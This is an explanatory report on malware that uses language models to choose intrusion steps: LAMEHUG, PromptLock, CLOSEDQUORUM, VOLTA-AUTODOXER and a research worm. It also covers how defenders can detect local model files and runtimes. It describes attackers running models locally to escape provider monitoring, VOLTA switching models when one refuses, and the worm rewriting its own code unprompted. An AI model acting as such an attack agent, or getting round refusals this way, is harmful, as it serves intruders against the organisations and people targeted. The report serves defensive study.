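# Detecting AI-driven attacks inside an organisation's network

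## What does it mean for an attack to run on an AI model inside the network?

An intrusion into an organisation's computers is a sequence of steps. The attacker gets into one machine, with a stolen password or a deceptive email, then looks at what it holds, collects more passwords, moves to other machines, and copies data or locks it up. Traditionally, a person chose those steps at a keyboard, or a programmer fixed them in advance in malicious software (malware). Now a program can also ask an AI language model what to do next and carry out the answer. The earliest known malware to integrate a language model dates from July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), an article on research by Cisco's Talos group.

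An onsite attacker model is a language model that runs on machines inside the victim's network and chooses the steps of an attack. The victim is left to detect it almost entirely alone, because no AI company is involved. If the malware used a model on a commercial AI company's servers instead, that company could read every question the malware sent. A model running on the victim's own machines also often creates no network traffic that a monitor could detect.

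### Weights, runtimes and agents

A language model takes in text and produces more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual design as layers of simple processing units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and anyone who has a copy of them effectively has the model. Running the trained model to get output is called inference.

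Some developers keep their models closed, holding the weights on their own servers and selling access. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The same report notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release and that people can use them where nobody monitors them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability.

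The weights are stored in one or more large files, whose size depends on the number of weights and the precision of each one. Eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or about 4 gigabytes when rounded to 4 bits each. This rounding, called quantization, reduces quality somewhat but can make a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

A model is a file of numbers that needs a program, called a runtime, to load it and perform inference. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examines three popular runtimes: llama.cpp, a basic command-line tool, and Ollama and LM Studio, which are built on llama.cpp and are easier to use. All three read GGUF files, which store a model's weights, vocabulary and description together. Ollama runs as a small server in the background. Other programs on the machine send it text through a local port (11434 by default)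 and get text back.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that converts the model's output into actions, and has tools to act with, such as a shell (the text interface through which a computer accepts commands) or access to files. In both coding assistants and AI-driven attacks, the program sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions, the model returns one action, and the program performs it and adds the result to the next message.

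Running an attack on a local model doesn't always work well. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a small local model drove an intrusion loop on ordinary hardware, with no cloud service or human operator. The loop itself worked, but the model completed only 10.9% of the tasks it attempted and failed systematically wherever it had to recover from an error. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) got better results from the small model that Google ships with its Chrome browser. It completed a simulated theft of a login key in 60% of trials when given an open-ended objective, and in 41 of 50 when given a numbered plan. An attacker who runs a small model locally seems to give up competence for privacy, though a failure rate that would exhaust a human intruder matters less when a program can try again on the next machine.

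### Four places the model can run

The simplest choice for an attacker is a commercial model service, a remote provider that answers requests over the internet. Talos analysed a Windows program of this type, CLOSEDQUORUM, which asks four commercial models to choose from a fixed list of next steps and follows the majority. Talos's copy contained dummy access keys, so the researchers never watched it run against a live target. The provider holds the best evidence because it receives the prompts. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, notes that commercial providers look for abuse and close the accounts behind it, and that a payment method leaves a trail for investigators. The victim's network monitoring shows only an encrypted connection to an address that many legitimate programs also use. But Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*,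 count the dependence on a remote service as a weakness of such malware, because the victim can block the address.

An attacker can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on their own server. No AI company then receives the prompts, and the connection goes to an address that isn't on any list of AI services. To the victim, the traffic resembles that between conventional malware and its operator. If the agent program also runs on the attacker's side and sends only finished commands, the victim's machines hold those commands but no trace of a model.

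In a variant of this attack, the model runs on a stranger's server. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected model server. Attackers sent it their whole working prompt, including about 74 tool definitions. Whoever operates the server can read what the attacker asks of the model, but most owners of exposed servers never look at these requests. Fishbein observes that they usually don't know anyone else is using the machine.

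The third place is a runtime that the victim already has, such as Ollama on a developer's laptop or a shared model server in the data centre. It may also be one that nobody chose to install. Fleshman and Lucas report that Chrome now downloads a model of 2 to 4 gigabytes to desktops, that Microsoft Edge is adding a similar feature, and that Windows offers a local model to applications on some newer PCs. Security people call using software already present "living off the land", and it is hard to detect because the attacker doesn't need to bring in a suspicious program. In Fleshman and Lucas's trials, the model's work produced no network traffic. However, the organisation owns the runtime, just as Symantec owned its decoy, and Oesch and colleagues recommend that owners log prompts, responses, user names and times. This is harder for models inside browsers, so Fleshman and Lucas ask vendors to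 start reporting model sessions to the organisation's administrators.

Finally, the attacker can copy the model's weights to a victim's machine and run the model there. This means transferring several gigabytes, which network monitoring may record. After that, the model needs no outside contact, though infected machines may still communicate with each other inside the network. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that works this way, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. Weaker infected machines send their questions to infected machines with a graphics processor.

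The term onsite attacker model covers the third and fourth places.

| Where the model runs | What an AI provider can observe | What network monitoring can show | What endpoint detection can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model service | Prompts, replies, account details | Encrypted connection to a known AI service | The program that connects, and the commands it runs |
| Attacker's own server | Nothing | Connection to an unfamiliar address | The same, if the agent program runs on the victim's machine; otherwise only the commands |
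| Runtime the victim already has | Nothing | Nothing, or internal traffic if the runtime is on another machine | The program that queries the runtime, the load on the hardware, the commands |
| Victim machine, with weights the attacker brought | Nothing | Perhaps the transfer of the file; later at most internal traffic | A new model file and a new runtime, as well as the load and the commands |

Endpoint detection is security software on individual machines that records activity and raises alarms. Its column is the fullest, but it applies only to machines that run such software, and only to the parts the software can monitor. The Windows detector that Canale and Soulis built, for instance, cannot monitor activity inside virtual machines or containers, which are isolated environments running on the same hardware.

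### How a security team works

Security teams rarely watch an attack as it happens and instead work from telemetry, the data that machines record about their own activity, such as which programs started, which connections they opened, and how much memory and power they used. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, logs a separate numbered event when a process (a running program) starts, when it opens a network connection and, if an administrator turns this on, when it looks up the address for an internet name. Larger organisations collect these records from all their machines in one place and run detection rules over them.

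A signature describes something already known to be bad, or at least already known. It might be an internet address, a phrase inside a file, or a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Signatures are quick to check, and an analyst can see at once why one matched. They miss anything new, and a hash stops matching after the smallest change to the file. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a machine or a user and flags departures from it. For language models, Oesch and colleagues give the examples of unusually many requests to generate scripts, or requests at odd hours. Anomaly detection can catch an attack that nobody has catalogued, but it also flags harmless behaviour, such as an accountant trying a new tool on a Sunday.

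Both methods produce alarms, and an analyst has to decide which ones deserve attention, a process called triage. The analyst looks at the records around the alarm, perhaps telephones the machine's owner, and closes the case or escalates it. Canale and Soulis estimate that a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, which adds up across a fleet of laptops scanned every hour.

Three numbers describe how good a detector is. Suppose four out of ten machines run an onsite attacker model. A detector flags five machines, and inspection shows that three of them run an attacker model.

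- Recall is the share of real cases that the detector catches: 3 of 4, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are real: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 2 of 6, or about 33%.

People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. Mistaken alarms affect both, but precision is the share of alarms that are correct, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless machines that are wrongly flagged. Because nearly every machine in a real network is harmless, even a tiny false positive rate can produce so many mistaken alarms that the real ones are hard to find.

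### One request, from prompt to command

If an intruder has placed a model file, a runtime and a small agent program on an office workstation, a single turn of the agent's loop can leave six kinds of trace: a file, a process, memory use, power use, a connection and a log entry.

The model first appears on disk as a file of several gigabytes, probably in GGUF format. When the runtime starts, the operating system can record a new process, its location and the program that launched it. The runtime then copies the weights from disk into memory, using the graphics processor's memory if there is a suitable one. Fleshman and Lucas measured roughly 3 gigabytes of graphics memory for Chrome's small model on a Windows laptop. Larger models need correspondingly more.

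The agent program then writes a prompt containing the goal, the permitted actions and what has happened so far, and sends it to the runtime's local port. This is technically a network connection, and the workstation's own records can show it. But the traffic never leaves the machine, so a monitor elsewhere on the network doesn't record it.

The runtime then performs inference. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the weights to generate the next token. It appends that token and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This takes a lot of arithmetic, so the processor draws more power during inference. On the laptop that Fleshman and Lucas used, a prompt took about 1.4 seconds with the graphics processor and 3.7 seconds without it, so a tool that samples the hardware once a minute could easily miss the activity.

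The runtime may write a log entry. Ollama's server log can show that a model was loaded, that a request was made, and the time, but it includes the wording of the prompt only if someone has switched on detailed logging, and perhaps not even then. Ollama also keeps a history file, from which Murtuza recovered all ten test prompts typed at the command line. Requests from other programs did not appear in that file, so an agent's requests would probably be missing too.

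The agent program extracts the proposed action from the reply and typically starts a shell to carry it out. The process record then shows which program started the shell, when, and with what command. This is the most useful trace for a defender because it shows what was done to the machine. It doesn't show whether the command came from a person, an ordinary script or a language model, since all three can produce the same one. An agent that works inside its own process, for example by editing files directly, starts no shell.

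The command's result then goes into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. Canale and Soulis suggest that a more elaborate detector than theirs might detect agents by looking for commands that follow the end of a model's reply, but they did not test this.

How much of this evidence survives depends on the software. On one workstation, Canale and Soulis compared a commercial coding assistant with a short home-made script that did similar things through a remote model service. The assistant left evidence everywhere they looked, including installation records and configuration folders, while the only evidence of the script was a connection and a shell.

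### Running, authorised, attacking

When a detector reports a model running on a machine, the security team still has to establish whether a model is really running, whether it is authorised, and whether it is attacking. Telemetry can show whether a model is running, within the limits above. It cannot by itself show whether the model is authorised, because that depends on a decision that someone in the organisation made and may not have written down. Whether the model is attacking depends on what its commands do, to which machines, under whose account and for what purpose.

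Whether a model is running on the network, whether it is authorised and whether it is carrying out an attack are separate questions. A developer who installs Ollama without asking is running an unauthorised model but not attacking anyone. This is shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval, and it is what Canale and Soulis designed their detector to find. They treat authorisation as the question that matters and assume that an agent does what its user asked, which is reasonable for staff but wrong for an intruder. An intruder who sends prompts to the company's own approved model server is using an authorised model to choose the steps of an attack. If the intruder's model runs on a rented server abroad, there is an attack but no model on the premises to find. A security tester hired to break in may run the same open-weight model, with the same commands, as a criminal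 would, and the only difference is that the tester has a signed contract with the organisation.

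## Which AI-driven attacks have been documented, and where did their models run?

Few cases of AI-driven malware are public, and they include malware from real campaigns, samples that nobody has seen in use, and prototypes that researchers built. Some of the models chose the next step of an intrusion, while others only worded a command that the programmer had already planned, or sorted data that the malware had already collected. Of the malware and prototypes described here, only LAMEHUG is confirmed to have been used against real targets, and its model ran on a remote service. All the examples of a model running inside the victim's network come from researchers.

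### LAMEHUG, July 2025

According to Help Net Security, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, reported the earliest known example, LAMEHUG, in real use in July 2025. CERT-UA said the malware arrived in emails to Ukrainian government bodies. It sent written instructions contained in its code to a model hosted by Hugging Face, a company that stores and runs AI models for others. The model turned the instructions into Windows commands, which the malware ran to gather information about the machine and collect documents.

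The programmer had fixed the goals in advance, and an ordinary script could have carried the same commands. From inside the victim's network, the malware's connection to the model would look much like any data scientist's connection to Hugging Face. CERT-UA's report shows that someone sent the malware to real targets, but not how many machines it infected or whether the model's commands worked on them.

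### PromptLock, August 2025

A month later the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's files and demands payment). The sample contained code to query gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through Ollama. ESET had found no attack that used the sample, which turned out to come from a New York University research project that Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ransomware 3.0*.

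The prototype gives the model a larger role than LAMEHUG does. The prototype, a program of about 10 megabytes, contains prompts and a small script interpreter but no ready-made attack scripts. The model writes those during the attack, which has four phases. First, the model inventories the machine and its files. Then it identifies files that look sensitive and reads them. Next, it chooses whether to encrypt, steal or destroy them, and writes a script to do so. Finally, it writes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files. After each script runs, the program sends the model another request to check whether the script worked and, if it failed, to provide corrections for a new attempt.

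Raz and colleagues tested this on simulated personal, company and embedded systems (small computers built into other equipment). They found that open models could produce working components and keep the loop going without a person, though programmers still chose the order of the phases. The team assumed that the attacker was already on the machine and could reach the model from it over the internet. They left out spreading to other machines, gaining higher privileges and evading endpoint detection. Their work therefore shows only what a model can do with one computer after a successful break-in.

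When such a sample mentions Ollama, the "local" runtime may be on the attacker's own server. The prototype can send its requests to any compatible interface, including a cloud service, and its system diagram shows the model running on an external server across the internet. Depending on how malware like this is configured, a victim might find either an unfamiliar outbound connection and no model file, or a model file of 10 gigabytes or more and no outbound connection. Only the address that the sample contacts can show where the model runs, so an investigator needs to check it before calling the case an onsite attacker model.

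Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because commercial providers block requests related to ransomware. The model writes different scripts on every run, so a hash of one script does little to help defenders recognise the next.

### A model that came with the PC

In 2025, the security company Dreadnode built a prototype that uses a model already shipped with the PC, so it needs no remote service or model download. Its narrow task was to find a badly configured Windows service on the same machine and use it to gain higher privileges. Dreadnode did not attack any outside party.

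This prototype meets the definition of an onsite attacker model, and it removes two traces that a defender might hope for, the large new file and the connection to an AI provider. The remaining traces are a program loading a model that it has no obvious reason to load and whatever that program then does to the machine. It is unclear how well the approach would work on harder tasks. The repeated trials by Fleshman and Lucas with Chrome's built-in model are a better guide to its reliability than a single demonstration.

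### Attackers and malware in 2026

*Threat Spotlight*, Cisco Talos' running list of its investigations, includes an August 2026 analysis of prompt logs from the computers of attackers who had used commercial tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. According to Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, most of them got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. The results depended heavily on the attackers' existing skill, with novices producing malicious tools with limited capabilities and advanced users building far more complex ones.

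An attacker who works this way uses the model from outside the victim's network, and the victim receives only the results. The analysis covers cloud-based AI, so it can't show how many attackers run their own models. Cisco Talos also reported in August on UAT-10147, its label for a Chinese-speaking cybercrime group that targets vulnerable web servers and uses agentic AI after breaking in. Attackers also used AI agents in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In both cases people directed the AI, which differs considerably from malware that consults a model by itself.

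CLOSEDQUORUM, the program that puts its next step to a vote of up to four commercial models, is much closer to that. Talos made it public on 22 September 2026. It is a Windows implant, a program that stays on an infected machine and carries out orders, and it is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An implant's orders normally come from the attacker's command-and-control server, and defenders look for the addresses of such servers to block them. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that this implant needs no such server because its orders come from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini.

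Help Net Security lists the models' options as stealing data, injecting code into another program, and setting up persistence (a way of surviving a restart). If there is a tie, the implant follows DeepSeek's choice first, then Qwen's, Mistral's and Gemini's. When all four models answer, DeepSeek's choice is always among the tied options, so the implant always follows it. The rest of the order matters only when DeepSeek returns no usable answer.

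The implant has modest autonomy. Fetterman regards it as an example of how attackers can reduce a phase of an attack to a few choices so that a model can handle it alone. Having so few choices also makes the model less necessary. Talos never saw the program run from start to finish, so it can't tell whether the vote works any better than performing the same steps in a fixed order.

The evidence comes from static analysis (reading a program's code without running it), which confirmed how the voting loop works. Development versions of the program show that the developer replaces the public version's dummy access keys with real ones when building a copy. Talos has no confirmation that anyone has used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim. However, it found traces in the file that connect the developer to posts about payment-card fraud on criminal forums, going back to 2025, so the program seems unlikely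 to be another university experiment.

Talos then reported VOLTA-AUTODOXER on 31 October, a borderline case for this report. It is an infostealer, a common type of malware that copies passwords, payment card details and login sessions from a computer and sends them to a criminal. Help Net Security's *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* describes how the program assembles a file on the victim, including their home address, employer and probable year of birth. The program also uses the stolen sessions to search the victim's email for purchase receipts that confirm the address.

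VOLTA doesn't use a model until this point, when it sends the file to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, and asks for an assessment of the victim. The model ranks the victim's assets by how easily a criminal could turn them into money and comments on the victim's password habits. The default model is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the reply contains the wording of a refusal, VOLTA tries Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and then Gemini 2.5 Flash.

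VOLTA finishes collecting data from the machine before any model receives a request. The model chooses no step of the intrusion, and the malware works without it. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* reports that a buyer who supplies no OpenRouter key still receives the stolen data. When VOLTA uses a model, it sends the stolen data to the criminal only after the reply arrives. The request travels over the victim's own internet connection, so the organisation has a chance of recording it. Detecting the request could give a security team one last chance to interrupt the theft, though probably a very short one. OpenRouter would already have the file on the victim by then.

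VOLTA deletes itself after running, but TechRadar's *This new Windows malware steals all your data* says it apparently leaves behind a log file showing what it collected and whether the AI assessment succeeded. That log would give an investigator unusually direct evidence that a model was involved. The Indian Express' *What is Volta-Autodoxer, new AI-enhanced malware profiling victims for hackers in seconds?* says it is unclear whether anyone has used the malware. According to TechRadar, Talos did not say where it found the malware or how many devices it had infected. The program is built from a template with slots for a customer's own settings, which suggests that the author means to sell it.

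### The Toronto worm

The most detailed evidence about an AI-driven attack that spreads through a network comes from an experiment by Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and several partner institutions. They tested a worm, which is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. Their worm uses a language model to examine each machine and work out an attack for it. A conventional worm, such as the WannaCry worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, carries a fixed set of attacks, and patching the flaws those attacks rely on stops the worm.

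The team used an open-weight model from 2025, without further training, that fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Models of this size tend to lose track of long tasks and repeat approaches that have already failed. To compensate, the team wrote a program around the model that divides the attack into phases, keeps notes on each target, checks new plans against past failures, and drops approaches that aren't working. Each action therefore takes several requests to the model, and each target takes hundreds.

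The test network, FakeCorp, consisted of 33 virtual machines that stood in for Linux servers, Windows systems and connected devices such as printers and cameras. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, such as a known software flaw or an ordinary lapse like a default password. The team ran the experiment 15 times. Each run started with one copy of the worm on one machine and lasted seven days, with no human involvement.

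On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities per run, gained administrator access to 23.1 hosts and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4. The paper gives the 23.1 hosts as 73.8% of the network, but this is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified. As a share of all 33 machines, it is 70%. The paper's replication figure, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 machines, so the two percentages aren't comparable and the counts are safer to quote.

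Individual attacks failed much more often than these averages suggest. Across all runs, the worm made 954 attempts to compromise a machine. It identified the right weakness in 785 of them, gained administrator access in 346 and replicated in 306, or roughly one attempt in three. Attempts most often failed because the model had the right idea but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for this by trying again, as each new copy worked independently and could compromise a machine that had resisted another copy. A defender investigating a compromised machine may well find earlier failed attempts, some from different sources.

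Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, so the team gave the worm access to published information about them. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It can therefore exploit vulnerabilities newer than its model's training if someone keeps its reference material up to date.

### Where the worm's model ran

The worm is designed to have infected machines with a graphics processor answer requests from weaker ones, which would make its model fully an onsite attacker model. But the 15 main runs did not test this part of the design. Guan and colleagues had 30 graphics processors for all the runs together and placed them in a shared pool outside the simulated company. Five FakeCorp machines were designated as graphics servers but had no graphics processors. Infected machines sent their requests back along the chain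 of infection to the first attacking machine, which forwarded them to the pool, and the answers returned by the same route.

The team tested the missing step separately by giving the worm administrator credentials for the five graphics servers, this time with real hardware attached, and having it set up the model there. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). When it only had to install a copy of itself that relied on a model elsewhere, it succeeded in 30 of 32 (93.8%). Most of the difference came from problems installing the software that serves a model. Breaking into a machine and starting a model on it have each worked in the laboratory, but the paper reports no measured run in which the worm did both and spread across the whole network on captured hardware.

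Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies of the model on many machines can stand in for one another. In the main runs, however, every request to the model went through the first attacking machine, so disconnecting it would presumably have cut off all the other copies of the worm from the model. The claim may well hold for the full design, but those runs can't confirm it.

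The hardware requirement also limits where such a model could run. Few office computers have a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues estimate from sales figures that 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory. An organisation with only laptops would have no machine suitable for a model of this size, unlike one that runs its own AI servers.

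### What a defender could have noticed

Guan and colleagues did not try to hide the worm, and it left consistent traces. Infected machines connected back to the copy of the worm that controlled them on unusual network ports. The worm added its own SSH keys to machines so that it could log in again without a password. It also took passwords from one machine and tried them systematically on others. None of these traces is unique to AI, and security teams already look for all of them.

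The team warns against relying on this list because the traces come from a prototype with no features for avoiding detection, and a real attacker could instruct the same model to hide its activity. During the experiment, the worm also rewrote its own code several times after a failed attempt, although nobody had instructed it to improve itself. The team therefore didn't trust the worm's own logs and checked every infected machine from outside. A company investigating a real case would have good reason to do the same, and to prefer records stored outside the infected machine.

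FakeCorp was also an easy target. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, whereas many companies divide their networks into separate segments. FakeCorp also had no endpoint detection, antivirus software or active firewall. The 70% figure therefore can't be used as a forecast for a real company. Because these defences were missing, the experiment also didn't test detection. It shows which traces existed, but gives no recall or false positive rate for any method of finding them.

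The worm's slow pace is probably the most encouraging result for defenders. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required so many requests to the model. That gives security teams time to respond if they notice the first infections. The shared pool supplied about ten simultaneous requests per run, roughly what a worm could manage after capturing a few graphics servers, so a worm starting with one server might be slower. Guan and colleagues expect the time to shrink as models and hardware improve.

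### Has anyone found an onsite attacker model in a real attack?

None of the cases above is a confirmed attack in which the model ran on the victim's own machines. LAMEHUG, CLOSEDQUORUM and VOLTA all depend on remote services. The closest real event may be the one that Symantec's decoy model server recorded, in which attackers used what they believed was someone else's model. The decoy recorded no evidence that they used it against the server's owner.

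This is weak evidence that such attacks aren't happening. A provider may notice abuse of its own service, and malware that contacts a provider has to contain an address and usually a key, which researchers can search for. An attack that uses a local model involves no provider, and if the model came with the PC, the attack doesn't have to add a model file either. Talos does look for this kind of malware. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a search for files that mention local runtimes, which is part of a wider toolkit whose findings the company is publishing gradually. But the known cases are bound to over-represent the malware that is easiest to find.

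| | Case | Where the model ran | What the model decided | Evidence of real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | LAMEHUG (2025) | Remote service, Hugging Face | The wording of commands for fixed goals | CERT-UA reported real targets; number of infections unknown |
| Samples without known victims | CLOSEDQUORUM (2026) | Up to four commercial services | The next step, from a fixed menu | None confirmed; placeholder keys in the public copy |
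| | VOLTA-AUTODOXER (2026) | Commercial models through OpenRouter | The ranking of stolen assets, after the malware has collected the data | Unclear |
| Laboratory work | PromptLock / Ransomware 3.0 (2025) | External server in the described design; a local runtime is possible | Which files to target, what to do with them, and the scripts | None; academic prototype |
| | Dreadnode prototype (2025) | On the PC, with a model already present | How to gain higher privileges on that PC | None; demonstration |
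| | Toronto worm (2026) | Shared pool outside the test network in the main runs; captured graphics servers in a separate test | Targets, attacks and responses to failure | None; isolated test network |

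## Can defenders find an attacker's model by its files?

An attacker who brings a model into the network has to put several gigabytes of weights on a disk, and the common formats for weights are easy to recognise. Defenders can find such a file fairly reliably by checking its contents, and less reliably by checking only its name. Neither search helps much if the model was already on the machine when the attacker arrived.

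### What a model looks like on disk

GGUF is the easiest format to identify. According to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, the first four bytes spell GGUF (47 47 55 46 in hexadecimal). Then come a version number, some counts, and a list of labelled entries called metadata. The weights fill almost all of the rest.

The metadata can give an investigator leads. The specification requires an entry for the model's general design, such as "llama", and recommends others for its name, author, licence and source address, and for the person who quantized it. But whoever makes or edits the file writes these entries, so they aren't proof.

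Archivists also identify GGUF files by their opening bytes. PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* (2026), an entry in the UK National Archives' registry of file formats, gives an eight-byte signature for version 2 of the format, made up of the letters GGUF followed by the version number. A security rule should match only the four letters, because one that matched all eight bytes would miss files in version 3, which the specification now describes.

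Files in safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, start with the length of a header rather than a fixed word. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the length takes up the first eight bytes and the header must begin with an opening brace, so the ninth byte is always 7B. That byte alone is weak evidence, because one random file in 256 has the same byte there. However, Hugging Face also limits the header to 100 megabytes, so the fifth to eighth bytes are always zero. A rule that checks all five bytes, then looks for the terms that describe each block of weights in the header ("dtype", "shape" and "data_offsets"), should rarely be wrong.

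The header also shows how big the model is. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains how a program can count a model's parameters, or weights, by fetching only the start of its file. GPT-2, an early language model, has 137 million parameters. A scanner could use this method on a company's disks to separate small models from those large enough to run an intrusion.

The third format, ONNX, is an open standard that works across many kinds of software and hardware. Flores, Lin and Reyes, writing for the security company Trend Micro, call it one of the most common. ONNX files have no fixed opening bytes like GGUF's, and many hold small models for jobs such as recognising objects in photographs. A language model in this format usually comes with other recognisable files, and finding them together is better evidence than the .onnx extension alone. Microsoft describes a package with a model.onnx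 file, a configuration file called genai_config.json, and the files used to split text into tokens.

File names can fail to identify a model even when nobody is hiding it. Ollama keeps weights in a folder called "blobs", where, as Ludwig (2026) explains in a tutorial, each file's name consists of "sha256-" and a hash of its contents, with no .gguf extension. The prompt template and the licence sit in the same folder under similar names. A second folder, "manifests", has a small text file for each model that lists its blobs. *How Ollama Stores and Runs Models Locally* (sudipidus, 2025) shows a folder listing with manifests for llama3, qwen3 and deepseek-r1, so an analyst who finds the manifests folder can read the models' names from it.

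### Would anyone notice the transfer?

A model's size follows from its number of parameters and the bits used for each:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with eight billion parameters, stored at 4.5 bits each, takes up 4.5 gigabytes, or 36 gigabits. Copying it over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 36 seconds if nothing else slows it down.

Real files are often slightly larger, because they also contain metadata and may store some weights more precisely. *GGUF Format & Quantization*, a set of unofficial notes, lists sizes for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.7 gigabytes, with poor quality, to about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. Defenders therefore can't identify a model from its file size alone.

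*PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, the log-analysis company Splunk's laboratory study of the New York University prototype, found that gpt-oss:20b took up about 13 gigabytes. It concluded that a malicious program that has to download such a large file is "simply not feasible". This seems too strong. The file would take under two minutes to copy between two machines on a 1-gigabit office network, and about 17 minutes to download over a 100-megabit internet connection. The same study mentions models below 2 gigabytes, which would cross the office network in under 16 seconds. The Toronto worm's model needed 80 gigabytes of graphics memory, and even a file that large would cross the office network in about 11 minutes.

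Nobody is likely to spot a 36-second transfer as it happens, so the defender depends on records of how much data each connection carried. Large model downloads are also becoming normal. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome checks for a new version of its built-in model whenever the browser starts, and every update downloads the whole model again. The source and destination of a transfer are more informative than its size. A 4-gigabyte transfer to a laptop from Google is probably a browser update, but the same transfer from another laptop is much stranger. An organisation that monitors only its internet connection won't record transfers between laptops.

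Disk use is an even weaker signal. A 4.5-gigabyte file occupies less than 1% of a 512-gigabyte drive. Ubergizmo (2026) reports that Chrome requires 20 gigabytes of free space before it downloads models that take up about 4, and that it deletes its model when space runs low. Free space on an ordinary PC can therefore change by several gigabytes without an attacker. Size is more useful for deciding which files to inspect. Few new files on an office PC exceed a gigabyte, and checking the first bytes of those few takes very little effort.

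### A published rule, step by step

Splunk's *Detection* page for its LLM Model File Creation rule gives the complete search that the company offers its customers. The rule works on Windows machines.

1. Sysmon, or another endpoint detection tool, records that a program has created a file. In Sysmon this is event 11.
2. Once an hour, the rule searches the events from between 70 and 10 minutes earlier. A new file therefore turns up in the results 10 to 70 minutes after its creation.
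3. The rule selects names that end in .gguf or .safetensors, names that contain "modelfile" (Ollama's term for a file of instructions for customising a model), and the names of certain program libraries from ggml, the code that does the arithmetic in llama.cpp.
4. It discards documents, spreadsheets, pictures and Python scripts. It also discards any name containing "Bentley.Civil", presumably because a piece of engineering software uses similar file names.
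5. It groups the remaining events by details such as machine, user, process, file path and hash. A last filter, empty at first, lets each organisation exclude files that it knows to be harmless.

The rule is off by default. Even after an administrator turns it on, its default settings create no alarm, so somebody has to read the results. Splunk probably chose these defaults to limit false alarms. It warns that the rule can flag model files from developers and researchers, approved test environments, automated pipelines, and other applications that store models for legitimate purposes, which covers nearly everyone with an honest reason to keep a model on disk. Splunk fairly presents the rule mainly as a way to find shadow AI and unauthorised downloads.

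The rule passes a test on recorded Sysmon events. Splunk's *Local Llms* offers recordings of this kind from laboratory runs of local runtimes in November 2025. Such a test can confirm that a rule matches the events it was written for, but measuring its false positive rate would require records from ordinary offices. An organisation can estimate its own rate by running the rule for a few weeks and counting the matches before treating them as alarms.

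The rule's biggest gap is in detecting models downloaded through Ollama, which stores the weights under a "sha256-" name that matches none of the patterns. The rule would probably detect the installation of Ollama itself, because of the ggml libraries, but not models downloaded later. It also has no pattern for ONNX files. The page's description mentions the older .ggml format, but the search matches only ggml's libraries, not model files ending in .ggml. Because the rule relies on file-creation events, it misses any model that was on the disk before logging began.

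### Names, contents and libraries

Searching full file paths can find some Ollama models that a search of file names alone would miss. Soto's *From Discovery to Defense* gives a sample search that matches any new file with "ollama" in its path, including weights in Ollama's default folder. But the search can miss weights if that folder has been moved, and people move it for ordinary reasons. Ludwig's tutorial, for example, explains how to put it on a larger disk.

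Short patterns also cause false matches. The same search looks for a runtime called Jan by matching those three letters anywhere in a file's path. If Sysmon records the creation of a spreadsheet called sales-jan.xlsx, the search will label it "Jan AI". An employee called Janet could produce many matches, since her name is probably in the path of every file in her user folder.

Defenders can also look for the runtime. Splunk's *Detection* page for a companion rule describes a search for the process names of eight runtimes, including Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, and for command lines that mention common AI programming libraries. This search doesn't need the model file, but it relies on the program having a familiar name.

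A content rule reads a file's opening bytes and ignores its name. It would recognise GGUF weights in Ollama's blobs folder and model files that someone has renamed, so it catches more attackers' models than a name rule does. Sysmon's creation event doesn't include those bytes, so the organisation needs a tool that opens files, either as they appear or in a regular disk scan, which also finds older models. The rule fails on encrypted or compressed files and on formats it doesn't cover. More importantly, it flags a data scientist's model just as readily as an attacker's, and is no better than a name rule at telling them apart.

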